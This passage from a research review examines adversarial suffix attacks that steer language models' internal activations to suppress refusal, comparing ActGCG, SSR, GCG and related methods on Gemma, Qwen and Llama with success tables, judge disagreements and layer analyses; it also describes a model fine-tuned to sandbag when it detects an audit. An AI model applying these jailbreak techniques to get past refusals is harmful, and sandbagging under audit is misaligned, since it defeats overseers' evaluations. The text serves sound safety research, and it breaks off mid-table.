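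Akar built the refusal vector from the harmful and harmless instructions of Arditi and colleagues, reading the activation at the last prompt token for Gemma and at the fifth token from the end for Qwen3, because Qwen3's template ends with an empty reasoning block. The vector points towards refusal, so the target for each request was the plain prompt's activations minus the vector. The search was the same as for German, except that the strength α was 1 instead of 2.

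The 22 test requests each came from a different category of harm. Without an optimised suffix, each of the four models complied with one to three of them. The phrase-avoidance rate is the share of answers that contain no phrase from a list of stock refusals, such as "I cannot help with that". The HarmBench rate is the share that the HarmBench classifier, a language model trained to grade such answers, labels as carrying out the request.

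| Model | Method | Phrase avoidance | HarmBench rate | 95% interval for HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Vector added directly, no string | 81.8% | 50.0% | 31–69% |
| Gemma-2-2B | String from activation target (ActGCG) | 90.9% | 27.3% | 13–48% |
| Gemma-2-2B | String from output loss (GCG) | 36.4% | 13.6% | 5–33% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | String from activation target (ActGCG) | 90.9% | 40.9% | 23–61% |
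| Qwen3-1.7B | String from output loss (GCG) | 100% | 50.0% | 31–69% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, which are wide because one request is worth 4.5 percentage points.

On Gemma, ActGCG's activation target was clearly better than the output loss at removing refusal phrases, with a gap of 12 requests. Even if the results were arranged as unfavourably to ActGCG as possible, fair coin tosses would give a split that uneven only about four times in a thousand. The HarmBench rates are much closer, with ActGCG ahead by three requests on Gemma and behind by two on Qwen. Chance could easily produce either gap, so these results give no good reason to prefer either loss for getting a model to comply.

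### Avoiding refusal phrases without complying

At least 14 of Gemma's 22 answers with an ActGCG string contained none of the listed refusal phrases but still did not carry out the request. A phrase test passes any answer without those phrases, including vague answers, answers to a different question and refusals in unusual wording. It also passes empty answers unless the experimenter checks for them separately.

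Winninger and colleagues describe several such cases from their own searches. With one GCG suffix, Gemma began with "Sure" and introduced a tutorial, then declined in the next sentence. A test that checks only the opening words would count this as compliance. With strings from SSR, their activation-based method, Llama responded to nearly all requests about bombs with recipes for cakes with an "explosion" of flavours, neither refusing nor answering the question.

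The gap between the two kinds of measure varies by model. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, graded answers to ordinary GCG attacks both with a list of refusal keywords and with GPT-4, which checked whether the answer did what the user had asked. Both methods gave a success rate of 47 per cent for Llama-2 13B, but for Gemma 7B the keyword test gave 90 per cent and GPT-4 gave 63. The researchers attributed the difference to late refusals and incomplete answers. A phrase-avoidance rate therefore can't be converted into a compliance rate with a fixed ratio, even though Akar found that it was roughly twice the HarmBench rate overall.

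Model judges also make mistakes. Winninger and colleagues show that a safety classifier marked a joke script with placeholder login details as harmful, and marked as safe another answer that they considered a successful attack. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found that their judge, Llama Guard 2, often missed fake news articles and political speeches. When they graded attacks on the 200 HarmBench requests with both Llama Guard 2 and the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 2 gave a lower success rate for GPT-4o (44 per cent against 56) but a higher one for GPT-4 (32 per cent against 26).

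Akar considered GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, but their safety filters made it hard to get scores from them. The HarmBench classifier was the more practical choice and is widely used. If its errors are about as large as the disagreements Huang and colleagues found, they could change Akar's results by two or three requests out of 22, which is too few to close the gap between six and 20.

### What the vector fails to cause and what the string loses

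To find out how much of the shortfall comes from the target itself, Akar subtracted the refusal vector directly from Gemma's activations at the template positions, with no string in the prompt:

| Strength α | Phrase avoidance | HarmBench rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.6% | 22.7% |
| 1.0 | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| 2.0 | 77.3% | 40.9% |

At the default strength of 1, the vector got Gemma to comply with 11 of 22 requests, and the ActGCG strings got it to comply with six. If we assume that a string can do no better than the vector it targets, 11 of the strings' 16 failures come from the vector and the other five from the strings themselves. For German, the vector failed on three of 30 questions and the strings on four. The weakness of the refusal vector therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two behaviours.

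The five-request gap between the strings and the vector is less certain. The intervals for the two rates, 13 to 48 per cent and 31 to 69 per cent, overlap considerably. Comparing results request by request would be a sharper test, but it would not settle the matter either. The evidence for a gap would be strongest if the strings had succeeded only on requests where the vector also did, leaving five requests on which only the vector worked. Even then, if the two methods were equally effective, a five-to-none split in either direction would occur by chance one time in 16.

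#### Why the vector is weaker than the German one

The refusal vector comes from requests alone, unlike the German vector, which comes from finished answers. Subtracting it makes a request look less like the ones that models refuse, but doesn't supply the content of a useful answer. The model still has to work that out from the request, and a model with 2.6 billion parameters may lack the knowledge to do so even when it no longer refuses. The edit also ends before the answer begins, so the model can still go back to refusing a sentence later.

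A single vector may also capture only part of what makes a model refuse. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on protecting models against attacks that estimate and remove the refusal direction, says researchers disagree about whether refusal is one-dimensional. It cites one study that found several independent directions, and another that found directions with different geometry but nearly the same effect on refusal. If the second study's finding holds for Gemma, subtracting more directions would not help much.

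#### Why the strings do worse than the vector

The simplest explanation, that the strings move the activations only part of the way, fits only some of the results. The token strings for German seemed to do this at α = 1. A string that got halfway to the refusal target should act like the vector at half strength. The strings produced six compliant answers, close to the half-strength vector's five, but they removed refusal phrases from 20 answers, compared with only 14 for the vector.

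If the strings fall short, raising the strength should also help, as it did for German. But an undershoot doesn't explain the refusal results. Akar found that the strings did slightly better at α = 0.5 than at 1, taking Gemma and Qwen3-1.7B together, and got worse above 1. Akar still used 1 as the default because the vector on its own works best between 1 and 1.5.

A better explanation is that the strings lower the refusal signal enough but disturb something else the model needs to give a useful answer. The strings were at least as good as the vector at stopping refusals. But if we assume that answers judged compliant contain no phrase from the refusal list, only six of the 20 non-refusing answers from the strings were compliant (30 per cent), compared with 11 of the 18 from the vector (61 per cent).

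The suffix could easily pull the model off topic, because it adds twenty unrelated tokens next to the request. Winninger and colleagues report that a large share of their attacks failed because the model answered an entirely different question. German answers could drift in the same way without losing points, since the language test ignores what the answer is about. Part of the contrast between the German and refusal results may therefore come from the tests. To check, an experimenter could grade the relevance of the German answers, or sort the non-compliant answers to harmful requests into late refusals, vague answers and answers to another question.

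#### Would a longer search help?

Akar repeated the refusal searches with 500 steps instead of 250. The HarmBench rate rose from 27.3 to 31.8 per cent on Gemma, a gain of one request, and from 40.9 to 54.5 per cent on Qwen3-1.7B, a gain of three. We would expect increases if the 250-step searches had not finished, but gains this small could also be luck.

After 500 steps, the Gemma strings still made the model comply with four fewer requests than the vector did. Fitting a soft string to the refusal target would help show whether a closer match increases compliance, but Akar fitted soft strings only for German. There is also no test of the refusal vector without a string on Qwen3-1.7B, so the results don't show how much the vector and the strings each contributed to the failures on that model.

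### Why did the loss fall about as far as for German?

Akar found no strong difference between the losses of the strings for German and those for refusal. This suggests that the refusal strings did not simply match their targets badly, because a bad match should have kept their losses high. The comparison uses strings optimised on many prompts at once, including some that another model had rewritten partway through, but Akar reports that the losses of strings for single requests fall in the same way.

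Akar suggests that the refusal vector may have more to do with avoiding certain phrases than with carrying out harmful requests. The direct test supports this only in part, because the vector removed refusal phrases from 18 answers and 11 were compliant, so it does more than change the wording. But if a perfect match produces compliance only half the time, an equally good match will change behaviour less for refusal than for German, so similar losses are consistent with different effects on behaviour.

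The losses are also less comparable than they look, because Akar divides each one by its starting value, which includes the disturbance from the initial row of x's. Suppose this disturbance is at right angles to the steering vector and adds 4 to the loss for both behaviours, and that both steering vectors have length 1. The German target, at α = 2, adds another 2² = 4, for a starting loss of 8. The refusal target, at α = 1, adds only 1, for a starting loss of 5. A string that only undoes the disturbance lowers the German loss by 50 per cent and the refusal loss by 80 per cent, without moving either set of activations along its steering vector.

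The real vectors have different lengths, and Akar's strings did more than undo the effect of the x's, since the refusal phrases disappeared. The example shows only that two losses can fall by similar fractions while the strings make different amounts of progress in the relevant direction.

Even within one search, the string with the lowest loss may fail. Winninger and colleagues tested 160 candidate strings from a 16-second SSR run on Llama-3.2-1B, all for the same request, and 92 of them jailbroke the model. The candidate with the lowest loss, 0.076, failed and got the bottom score from their judge, while the candidate with the best score had a loss of about 0.11. They call the result counter-intuitive, but the loss measures only the refusal signal. Once that signal is low enough, the meaning lost by lowering it further may outweigh the gain.

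### The disagreement over SSR

ActGCG's HarmBench rates are modest, but Winninger and colleagues report much higher success for SSR, which also has no behavioural term. They tested the probe and direction versions and one that shrinks the output of attention heads linked to refusal.

| Model | Probe | Direction | Attention | Output loss (GCG) | No string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 84% | 54% | 34%* | 53% | 0% |
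| Llama-3.2-1B | 88% | 53% | 14%* | 6% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 40% | 28%* | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91% | 95% | 94% | 85% | 12% |

An asterisk marks a figure that counts several attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The GCG figure for Gemma also appears to count several attempts, because it equals Winninger and colleagues' success rate for ten attempts.

GCG almost never worked on the two Llama models, but the probe version of SSR succeeded on at least 80 per cent of requests. If these figures are right, lowering an internal signal is often enough to make a model comply. The Qwen results are weaker evidence for this, because targeting randomly chosen heads in the last layers worked about as well as targeting the heads linked to refusal. Winninger and colleagues therefore concluded that any added string might break that model.

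Akar reran the direction version on Gemma with the 22 requests. When the loss covered only the last token, as in the original code, all 22 answers avoided refusal phrases but only one was compliant, a HarmBench rate of 4.5 per cent. The interval for one success in 22 runs from about 1 to 22 per cent, so bad luck with the requests doesn't explain the gap from 54 per cent. When the loss covered all the template positions, five answers were compliant. ActGCG produced six, so on this test its squared-distance loss has no clear advantage over the cosine loss at the same positions.

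#### Judges

Akar attributes the discrepancy in success rates to the judge, and reports that grading the original SSR outputs with the HarmBench classifier gave substantially lower rates than the published ones, but provides no figures. Winninger and colleagues first filtered out explicit refusals with a word list, then had a language model score the remaining answers, and checked ambiguous cases by hand. This is much stricter than phrase matching, and they explain at length why phrase matching is not enough.

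Still, the result could depend heavily on the judge. The answers in Akar's rerun score 100 per cent on one measure and 4.5 per cent on another, so a different judge could report almost any rate in between. Winninger and colleagues themselves say SSR is harder to grade than GCG, because its answers are more varied and have no fixed opening.

The two studies' results are much closer for ordinary GCG on Gemma. Winninger and colleagues found a success rate of 20 per cent for single attempts, and Akar found 13.6 per cent. The agreement may be partly accidental, because the earlier study used longer strings and at least twice as many steps. But it suggests that the two judges don't differ widely on every kind of answer, and that the disagreement over SSR has to do with the answers it produces or with how Akar reran it.

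#### Losses

Akar's rerun uses the cosine loss from the SSR code, not the projection loss printed in the SSR paper, and the difference could matter for compliance. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first measuring refusal and the second representing the user's request. The activation (−3, 4) has a cosine of −0.6 with the refusal direction (1, 0), and (−3, 0) has a cosine of −1. Minimising the cosine would therefore select (−3, 0), which no longer represents the request. The projection is −3 in both cases. The printed formula also has a second term that keeps the rest of the activation in place, so its loss would be lower for whichever activation stayed closer to the original request.

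If Akar kept the default strength of 1 for the rerun, the target cosine was −1. No activation is likely to reach that value, because it would have to point exactly opposite the refusal direction, but the search would keep pushing towards it. We would then expect answers that never refuse and rarely help, which is what Akar found. Winninger and colleagues also suspected a problem with their choice of loss, because the direction version did worse than the probe version on three of the four models, even though the two should be nearly equivalent.

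#### Requests and search settings

Winninger and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench, in which 46 per cent of the entries concern cybersecurity. They found that this skewed their probes and refusal directions towards hacking, so much that models answered questions about bombs by writing Python classes named "Bomb". A method with that bias should do better on AdvBench than on Akar's requests, which are spread evenly over 22 kinds of harm.

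The searches also differ. Winninger and colleagues chose two to five targets depending on the model and kept a pool of candidates so that the search could return to an earlier string when it got stuck. They warn that the many settings make their results hard to reproduce on other models. The rule for choosing the final string from the pool could also make a large difference. Their run with 160 candidates fails if the rule takes the string with the lowest loss, but succeeds if it accepts any string that works.

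Publishing success rates from both judges on both sets of answers would separate the effect of the judge from other differences between the studies. A rerun with the printed projection loss on the original AdvBench requests would then test the effects of the loss and the choice of requests. Akar did not rerun the probe version, so the only objection so far to its 84 per cent for Gemma is the general one about judges. Until someone runs these tests, SSR's published rates and those from Akar's rerun remain uncertain estimates of how often lowering the refusal signal leads to compliance.

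### Adding an internal term to an output loss

Two methods from 2024 combine an internal signal with an output loss. IRIS, by Huang and colleagues, rewards a chosen answer and penalises activation along the refusal direction. On Llama 3, it succeeded on 50 per cent of 50 requests, compared with 2 per cent for plain GCG, though some of the gain came from a better choice of target answer. In AttnGCG, by Wang and colleagues, the internal term rewards attention to the suffix. This method raised the average success rate on seven models from 64.3 to 70.6 per cent, as judged by GPT-4. In both cases the internal term seems to guide the search to better strings. But the output term still rewards an answer to the actual request, which strings optimised on activations alone tend not to produce, so neither result shows that lowering the refusal signal is enough by itself.

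## Why can an internal change fail to reach the output?

Akar's refusal strings changed what Gemma wrote, though most of its answers did not carry out the request. In some other experiments, the string changes the activations that the search scores, but the model's answer stays the same. Later layers may reverse the change before it reaches the text. Or the researchers may be measuring something that the model doesn't use to produce its answer, so even a large change in it can have little effect.

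### Matching a single layer

Winninger and colleagues tested how the choice of layers affects success on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 16 layers. They used the probe version of SSR, which looks for a suffix that makes a linear classifier label the prompt's activations as harmless. The suffix had only three tokens. In one test it had to satisfy the classifier for layer 5, and in two others it also had to satisfy the classifiers for one or two later layers:

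| Layers matched | Successful attempts | Probability of "harmless" after layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | Fell back quickly |
| 5 and 14 | 54% | Stayed at about 0.6 until the last layers in successful attempts, fell back in failed ones |
| 5, 10 and 14 | 100% | Stayed at about 1.0 |

When the search targeted only layer 5, it succeeded in moving that layer's activations into the harmless region. Over the next few layers, the activations moved back, and the model refused.

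Winninger and colleagues explain this by how the refusal direction changes from layer to layer. They computed a direction for each layer and found that the directions differ in the early layers but are nearly identical from about two thirds of the way through the network, with cosine similarities close to 1. This held for all four models they studied. Classifiers trained on one late layer also worked on other late layers. In their view, later processing can still reverse a change at layer 5 because the model's representation of harm has not yet settled. A change at layer 10 comes at about the point where the representation settles, and it tends to last.

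An internal change could fail to reach the output because the refusal direction differs between early and late layers, even if no layer reverses the change. Suppose a string moves the activation by −5 along the layer-5 direction, which has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the layer-12 direction. If the change carries forward intact, it amounts to only −1 along the layer-12 direction. A refusal signal of 3 would fall to 2, and the model would probably still refuse.

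The harmful request may also reverse the change. A suffix can't alter the activations at the words before it, so those positions still represent the request as harmful, and attention in any later layer can copy that information to the last position. Suppose the string lowers the refusal signal at layer 5 from 2 to −2, and each of the next four layers adds 1 from the request. By layer 9 the signal is back at 2. A search with a target at layer 10 would have to find a string that also limits these additions, perhaps by drawing attention away from the request, as successful GCG suffixes do in Gemma.

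The model may also have backup components that compensate for the change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point to earlier work on components that are normally inactive but take over when researchers disable another component. Winninger and colleagues found signs of redundancy when they aimed their search at attention heads linked to refusal. They had to target three or four heads to get a reasonable success rate, whereas an earlier study had weakened refusal considerably by disabling only the most important head.

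Simple tests could distinguish between these explanations. If the change persists along the layer-5 direction in later layers, nothing has reversed it, and it was mostly in the wrong direction for those layers. If the change lasts only when the experimenter blocks attention to the words of the request, the request was restoring the refusal signal.

The layer experiment covers one small model and three combinations of layers. It doesn't include a test of layer 10 or layer 14 alone, so one well-placed target might work as well as three. Winninger and colleagues say they ran out of time to compare enough strategies to draw a conclusion. They also don't give the number of attempts beside the success rates, so it is hard to judge how precise the 54 per cent is. The difference between never succeeding and always succeeding is harder to attribute to chance, unless they made very few attempts.

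#### Easy to match, hard to make last

Winninger and colleagues also found that the search converges fastest on early layers. A match may therefore be least likely to last at the layers where it is easiest to achieve. To address this, they use early layers as intermediate targets. Once a string has moved the activations to the harmless side at layers 5 and 10, the search has less left to do at layer 14.

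Two other studies give mixed evidence on whether later layers are harder to control. Cardoso and colleagues used GCG to activate features in Gemma-2-2B and found that, relative to the strongest activations in ordinary text, GCG did worse towards the later layers. But Thompson and colleagues found that the middle layers of Pythia-12B were the hardest to move along random directions. The difficulty probably depends on the model and the target as well as on the layer's depth.

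Two of Akar's four target layers for Gemma-2-2B are in the last third of the network, so Akar's strings should be less prone to the problem that Winninger and colleagues found at layer 5. The results agree with this, since Gemma rarely gave a stock refusal, and so the reduction in the refusal signal usually seems to have lasted to the output.

### Can a string last longer than a direct edit?

Winninger and colleagues compared adversarial strings with direct steering by running harmful sentences through Llama-3.2-1B in four ways, with 60 sentences per run. The first run used the plain sentences, and the second added random tokens. The third added suffixes from the steering version of SSR, with targets in layers 5, 8, 10 and 14. In the fourth, they left the text unchanged and edited the activations along the refusal direction in the same four layers.

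After a direct edit, the activations soon moved back towards refusal, until the next edit pushed them away again. With the SSR suffixes, the activations' cosine similarity to the refusal direction stayed negative through the rest of the network. It was lower than in the edited run even in layers 11 to 13, which the search had not targeted.

The researchers think that direct edits create activations the model would not produce on ordinary text, and that later layers then correct them. Their principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most, supports the first idea. The edited activations stayed separate from those of the plain sentences through all the layers. In the deeper layers, the activations with an SSR suffix looked much like those with random tokens.

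The refusal signal came back after the edit, but the rest of the activations stayed unusual. If the later layers were correcting the edit in general, we would expect the activations to become more normal overall. A simpler explanation is that an edit acts only in the layers where the experimenter applies it, whereas a suffix stays in the prompt and every later layer can attend to it. Between layers 10 and 14, nothing renews the edit, and the harmful request can keep adding to the refusal signal.

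The comparison also favours the strings in two ways. The researchers included only suffixes that had jailbroken the model, so the average probably leaves out suffixes whose effect faded after layer 10. The strings also had a more extreme target, a steering coefficient of −3, which would reverse the refusal signal and double its size. The edits used −2, which only reverses it. The experiment therefore shows that some strings can keep the refusal signal low through the whole network, but not that the effects of strings generally last longer than those of equally strong edits.

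Measured by KL divergence, the SSR suffixes changed the distribution of activations about as much as random suffixes did, but only the SSR suffixes reversed the refusal signal. The overall size of an internal change is therefore a poor guide to whether it will affect refusal, which matters when choosing a loss.

### Does the model use the direction that researchers measure?

A direction in activation space can correlate perfectly with a behaviour and have no effect on it. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and returns $x$:

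$$x \;\mapsto\; h = (x,\, 0,\, x) \;\mapsto\; y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The value $h_1$ always equals the input, so a probe that reads it would predict the output perfectly. But the output doesn't depend on $h_1$, and Makelov and colleagues call such a direction "causally disconnected". They call $h_2$ "dormant", meaning that it is 0 for every input but setting it to another number would change the output. Only $h_3$ carries the signal from input to output.

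In this network, any input that changes $h_1$ changes $h_3$ by the same amount, so a search that scores only $h_1$ would still work. In a language model, two values that rise and fall together on ordinary text may not do so on gibberish. If only one of them affects the output, a search that scores only the other could reach its target exactly and leave the output unchanged.

An experimenter can check for this by editing the activations directly, but that test can mislead too. In the method that Makelov and colleagues examine, called activation patching, the experimenter runs a model on one input and replaces part of its activations with values from another input. Along a single direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

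$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

where $A$ is the input that supplies the new value and $B$ is the input the model is processing.

If $x = 3$ for $A$ and $x = 1$ for $B$, the hidden values are (3, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1). If $v$ points equally along $h_1$ and $h_2$, the patch adds (1, 1, 0) to the hidden values for $B$, which become (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3. The patch produces this output by using the difference in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$. Neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ carries the signal on real inputs, so the result does not prove that $v$ does.

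No input can have the same effect this way, because $h_2$ is 0 for every input. A steering target could therefore pass the direct test even though no string can produce it. This is another reason adding a vector directly may work better than using a string chosen to match it.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the three labels partly depend on how we describe the toy network. If we rotate the axes of its hidden layer, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, so they consider the distinction more meaningful there.

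They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers patched in activations from a sentence with the opening names swapped, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100 per cent reduction means the preference has disappeared on average, and a larger one means the model now favours the wrong name.

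Replacing all the hidden values in one MLP raised the preference for the correct name by 8 per cent. Patching a single direction within the same MLP, found by optimising for its effect on the output, reduced the preference by 46.7 per cent. This is odd, because replacing all the values had almost no effect. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. If the remaining part had carried the signal on ordinary sentences, removing the inert part should have made little difference.

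This MLP has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching in the residual stream is less prone to this illusion. A direction there reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, and still by 127.5 per cent after the corresponding removal. Steering vectors such as Akar's act on the residual stream, so the problem should affect them less than it affects methods that target the hidden values of an MLP.

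The distinction also suggests another explanation for the layer experiment. Winninger and colleagues' classifiers could tell harmful from harmless prompts with more than 95 per cent accuracy as early as the third layer, yet moving the activations across the classifier's boundary at layer 5 never changed the answer. The early direction may only correlate with harm, while the model uses other information to decide whether to refuse. To test this, an experimenter could remove the direction at layer 5 alone, with no string in the prompt. If the model kept refusing, the direction would be a poor target for any search.

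### When the features change but the model hardly does

A string can change the features measured by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without changing the language model's answer. An SAE is a separate network that breaks an activation $h$ down into feature values $z$, most of which are zero for any one activation. Researchers label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. The language model computes its answer from $h$ and does not use $z$, so a string can affect the answer only through its effect on $h$.

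Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a version of GCG to measure how much the features change when one token of a text changes. They tested two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3-8B on pairs of unrelated texts, such as a harmful instruction and a harmless one, or a business headline and a sports headline. After each text they added "The previous sentence is about" and read the features at the last token. They then replaced one token of the first text, at each position in turn, or added one at the end.

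The main measure was overlap, the share of the most active features that two texts have in common. Overlap changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The search therefore used a smooth substitute to shortlist tokens, then chose between the candidates by their actual overlap.

Changing a single token could nearly double the feature overlap with the unrelated text. When the goal was to make the features as different as possible, the overlap with the original text fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. The researchers could also switch on over 60 per cent of selected individual features that the unrelated text activated and the original did not, and attempts to switch features off succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. They consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest values for the original text. Many of those may be dead features, which no input can activate.

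Some of this instability appears without any attack. When the researchers had a language model replace one word with a synonym, the overlap with the original text fell to between 66 and 73 per cent, although the meaning hardly changed. But synonyms never switched the selected individual features on or off, so the results for those features depend on the search.

One reason for the instability could be that SAEs have sharp cut-offs. The SAE for Llama keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Suppose it keeps two, and three features have raw values of 5.00, 1.02 and 0.98. If the second falls by 0.03 and the third rises by 0.03, the third replaces the second and the overlap drops to a half. A very small change in the activations could cause this. But this can't be the full explanation, because in one of Li and colleagues' examples only two of the five strongest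 features stayed in the top five.

#### Did the model's own activations change?

Li and colleagues trained linear probes directly on the models' activations. Each probe detected one broad property of the original texts, such as whether a prompt was harmful or whether a film review was positive. They drew 600 altered texts for each probe and counted how often the probe missed the property. Across three models and four datasets, the share of misses rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The largest increase was for positive sentiment in Gemma-2-2B. For harmful prompts, the increase was at most 2.3 points.

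The original property was therefore still easy to find in the activations after the features had changed. This is good evidence that SAE features can give a misleading picture of what a model represents, but weaker evidence that the activations barely changed. The probes tested for one property of the original text, and one new token rarely removes the subject or mood of a whole sentence. They would not have detected anything new that the activations also represented. The researchers also drew the 600 texts at random from a much larger set of attacks, so some may have had little effect on the features.

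The evidence on generated text is even more limited. Li and colleagues had the models complete the sentence "The previous sentence is about" and checked some of the results by hand. The summaries sometimes differed from those for the original texts, but rarely mentioned anything related to the new token. This qualitative check of short summaries has no success rate and doesn't show how often the models would have answered a question differently or stopped refusing.

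In a string search, a loss based on SAE features may reward crossing a cut-off, so a string could reach the target set of features without changing the activations enough to affect the answer. Akar's squared-distance loss doesn't have this problem, because a small change in the activations makes only a small change in the loss.

### Strings that maximise a feature

Other researchers have searched for strings that activate one chosen feature, neuron or direction as strongly as possible. This would seem to be a good source of evidence on whether internal changes reach the output, but most of these studies stop at the activation:

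| Study | Target of the search | What the researchers measured | Test of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | A neuron, a random direction or the score of a next token | Activation, next-token score, fluency of the string | No |
| Graham and colleagues, feature task | One of 205 SAE features | Activation, fluency of the string | No |
| Graham and colleagues, probe test | The direction of a trained probe | Wrong answers | Yes |
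| Cardoso and colleagues | One of 486 SAE features | Activation, human ratings of the string | No |
| Li and colleagues | Overlap of SAE features, or one feature | Features, probes on the activations | A few summaries |

Thompson and colleagues did change the output in one experiment, where they found twelve-token prompts that made Pythia-12B's most probable next token "dog", "AI" or "grand", while banning variants of the target word from the prompt. But the loss scored the next token itself, so this success isn't evidence that a change in activations carries over to the text. Nobody had linked the random directions to a behaviour, so there was none to test.

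Graham and colleagues illustrate the idea behind their benchmark, *ContextBench*, with an opening diagram in which a rewritten prompt maximises a feature and the model goes from refusing a dangerous request to complying. The benchmark's feature task scores only the activation and whether the string reads naturally.

These studies mostly test what activates a feature, not what the feature does once active. Cardoso and colleagues, for example, searched for a string that would activate two features together, one for text about magnets and one for the Marvel films. The result contained the phrase "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. If the model had gone on to write about magnets, the word "magnet" in the prompt would have been enough to explain it. To show that the feature affects the answer, an experimenter would have to keep the string in the prompt, hold the feature at its normal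 value and see whether the answer changes.

An extremely high activation may not produce a proportionally large change in the output, since later layers rarely or never receive such values. For the Gemma features in *ContextBench*, for example, the best method found fairly natural strings with an average activation 3.8 times the highest value among the reference examples from ordinary text.

The label of a feature may also be wrong. Graham and colleagues report one feature whose published description misled GPT-4o when they asked it to write an activating text. In their searches, the feature responded mostly to the number "1". An experimenter who trusted the description could maximise this feature, see no change in the expected behaviour, and wrongly conclude that internal changes don't reach the output.

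### A probe direction that changed the answers

The probe test by Graham and colleagues gives a clearer positive result. They fine-tuned a Gemma-2 model to sandbag (give wrong answers on purpose to hide an ability) on science questions whenever a system log in the prompt suggested that somebody was auditing it. They then searched for a prefix that would trigger this behaviour.

The researchers first used a loss that rewarded higher scores for wrong answers. The resulting prefixes did not resemble the real audit logs. When each was mixed with three genuine triggers, GPT-4o picked out the artificial one every time. The researchers then trained a linear probe to detect the trigger in the model's activations and searched for strings that moved the activations along the probe's direction. These strings were much closer to the intended trigger and produced sandbagging in nearly 100 per cent of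 cases.

This second search used a fluency penalty on the string but no behavioural term, so its effect on behaviour carried over from the activations. It was also better than the search on output loss at finding something like the real trigger, plausibly because the probe responds when a string partly resembles an audit log, while a wrong answer gives the search little information about what an audit log looks like.

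The result depends on an unusually favourable set-up. The researchers themselves trained the model to give wrong answers after a trigger, audit logs, so the direction that detects the trigger is likely to feed into the behaviour. They also needed many examples of the trigger to train the probe, and an investigator looking for an unknown trigger would not have them.

Wrong answers are also easier to cause than most behaviours. In the searches with an output loss, some prefixes worked by placing a second question before the real one or by switching the model to another task. A prefix from the probe search could in principle cause wrong answers in similar ways. Running the same prefixes on the model before fine-tuning would show how many of the errors depend on the trained link.

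Directions for emotions, sentiment or personas have a similar problem, because they can represent the mood of the prompt or of the answer. A vector computed from cheerful and gloomy reviews might track only the mood of what the user wrote. In that case, a string full of cheerful words would increase the activation along the vector but still get a neutral answer. Akar's check for German suggests separating the two by using the same questions in both sets of examples and varying only the answers.

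*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* showed in its test of steering towards an "evil" persona that a prompt can come close to the target activations without changing the answer. A researcher searching for a persona string would therefore need to report how far the string moved the activations along the persona vector itself, and have judges rate the answers without seeing the string.

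## Do the strings work on other prompts and other models?

Akar's main results come from running a separate search for each question and testing the resulting string on the same model. A string would be much more useful if it also worked on questions and models not used in the search.

### Fitting one string to many prompts

A universal search adds up the losses and gradients of all $N$ training prompts. With Akar's activation target, the total loss favours strings that have the same effect on every prompt. Let $r_j$ be the change that the string makes to the activation on prompt $j$, at one layer and position. If we ignore the effect of steering in lower layers on the targets in higher ones, the loss for that prompt is the squared distance between $r_j$ and $\alpha v$. With $\bar r$ as the average change, the total is

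$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert r_j - \alpha v \rVert^2 = N\,\lVert \bar r - \alpha v \rVert^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert r_j - \bar r \rVert^2$$

The first term on the right measures how far the average change is from the steering vector, and the second measures how much the change varies between prompts. The second term is zero when the search uses only one prompt.

Suppose the target change is (2, 0) and there are two training questions, one about leaves and one about trains. The first string changes the activation by (2, 0) on the leaves question and (0, 2) on the trains question, giving losses of 0 and 8. The second string changes it by (1.5, 0.5) on both questions, with a loss of 0.5 each time. A search on the leaves question alone would return the first string, while a universal search would return the second, because its total loss is 1 rather than 8.

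Zou and colleagues scale the prompts' gradients to the same length before adding them, so that no prompt dominates. They start with one prompt and add the next only when the string works on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than using all the prompts from the start. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a universal suffix trained on 25 harmful requests succeeded on 88 per cent of them and on 84 per cent of 100 new ones. Separate searches for single requests succeeded 56 per cent of the time. The universal search does more computation per step, but the extra prompts may also help it avoid local minima that exist for only one prompt.

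### New questions and new requests

For German, Akar trained each universal suffix on 20 questions and tested it on 30 new ones. The suffixes produced German answers to 90 per cent of the training questions and 73.3 per cent of the new ones on Gemma-2-2B, 95 and 80 per cent on Qwen3-1.7B, and 95 and 96.7 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B. On Gemma, a single suffix worked on 22 of the 30 new questions, compared with 26 of 30 when each question had its own search. Gemma's drop between training and new questions may be due to chance, which would produce a drop at least that large about 14 per cent of the time.

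For refusal, Akar used two sets of requests. One has 22 training and 22 new requests, each drawn from 22 categories of harm. The other has 20 training requests from four categories, 20 new requests from the same categories and 20 from four others. These are the HarmBench rates:

| Source model | 22 categories: training | 22 categories: new | Four categories: training | Four categories: new | Other categories |
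|---|---|---|---|---|---|
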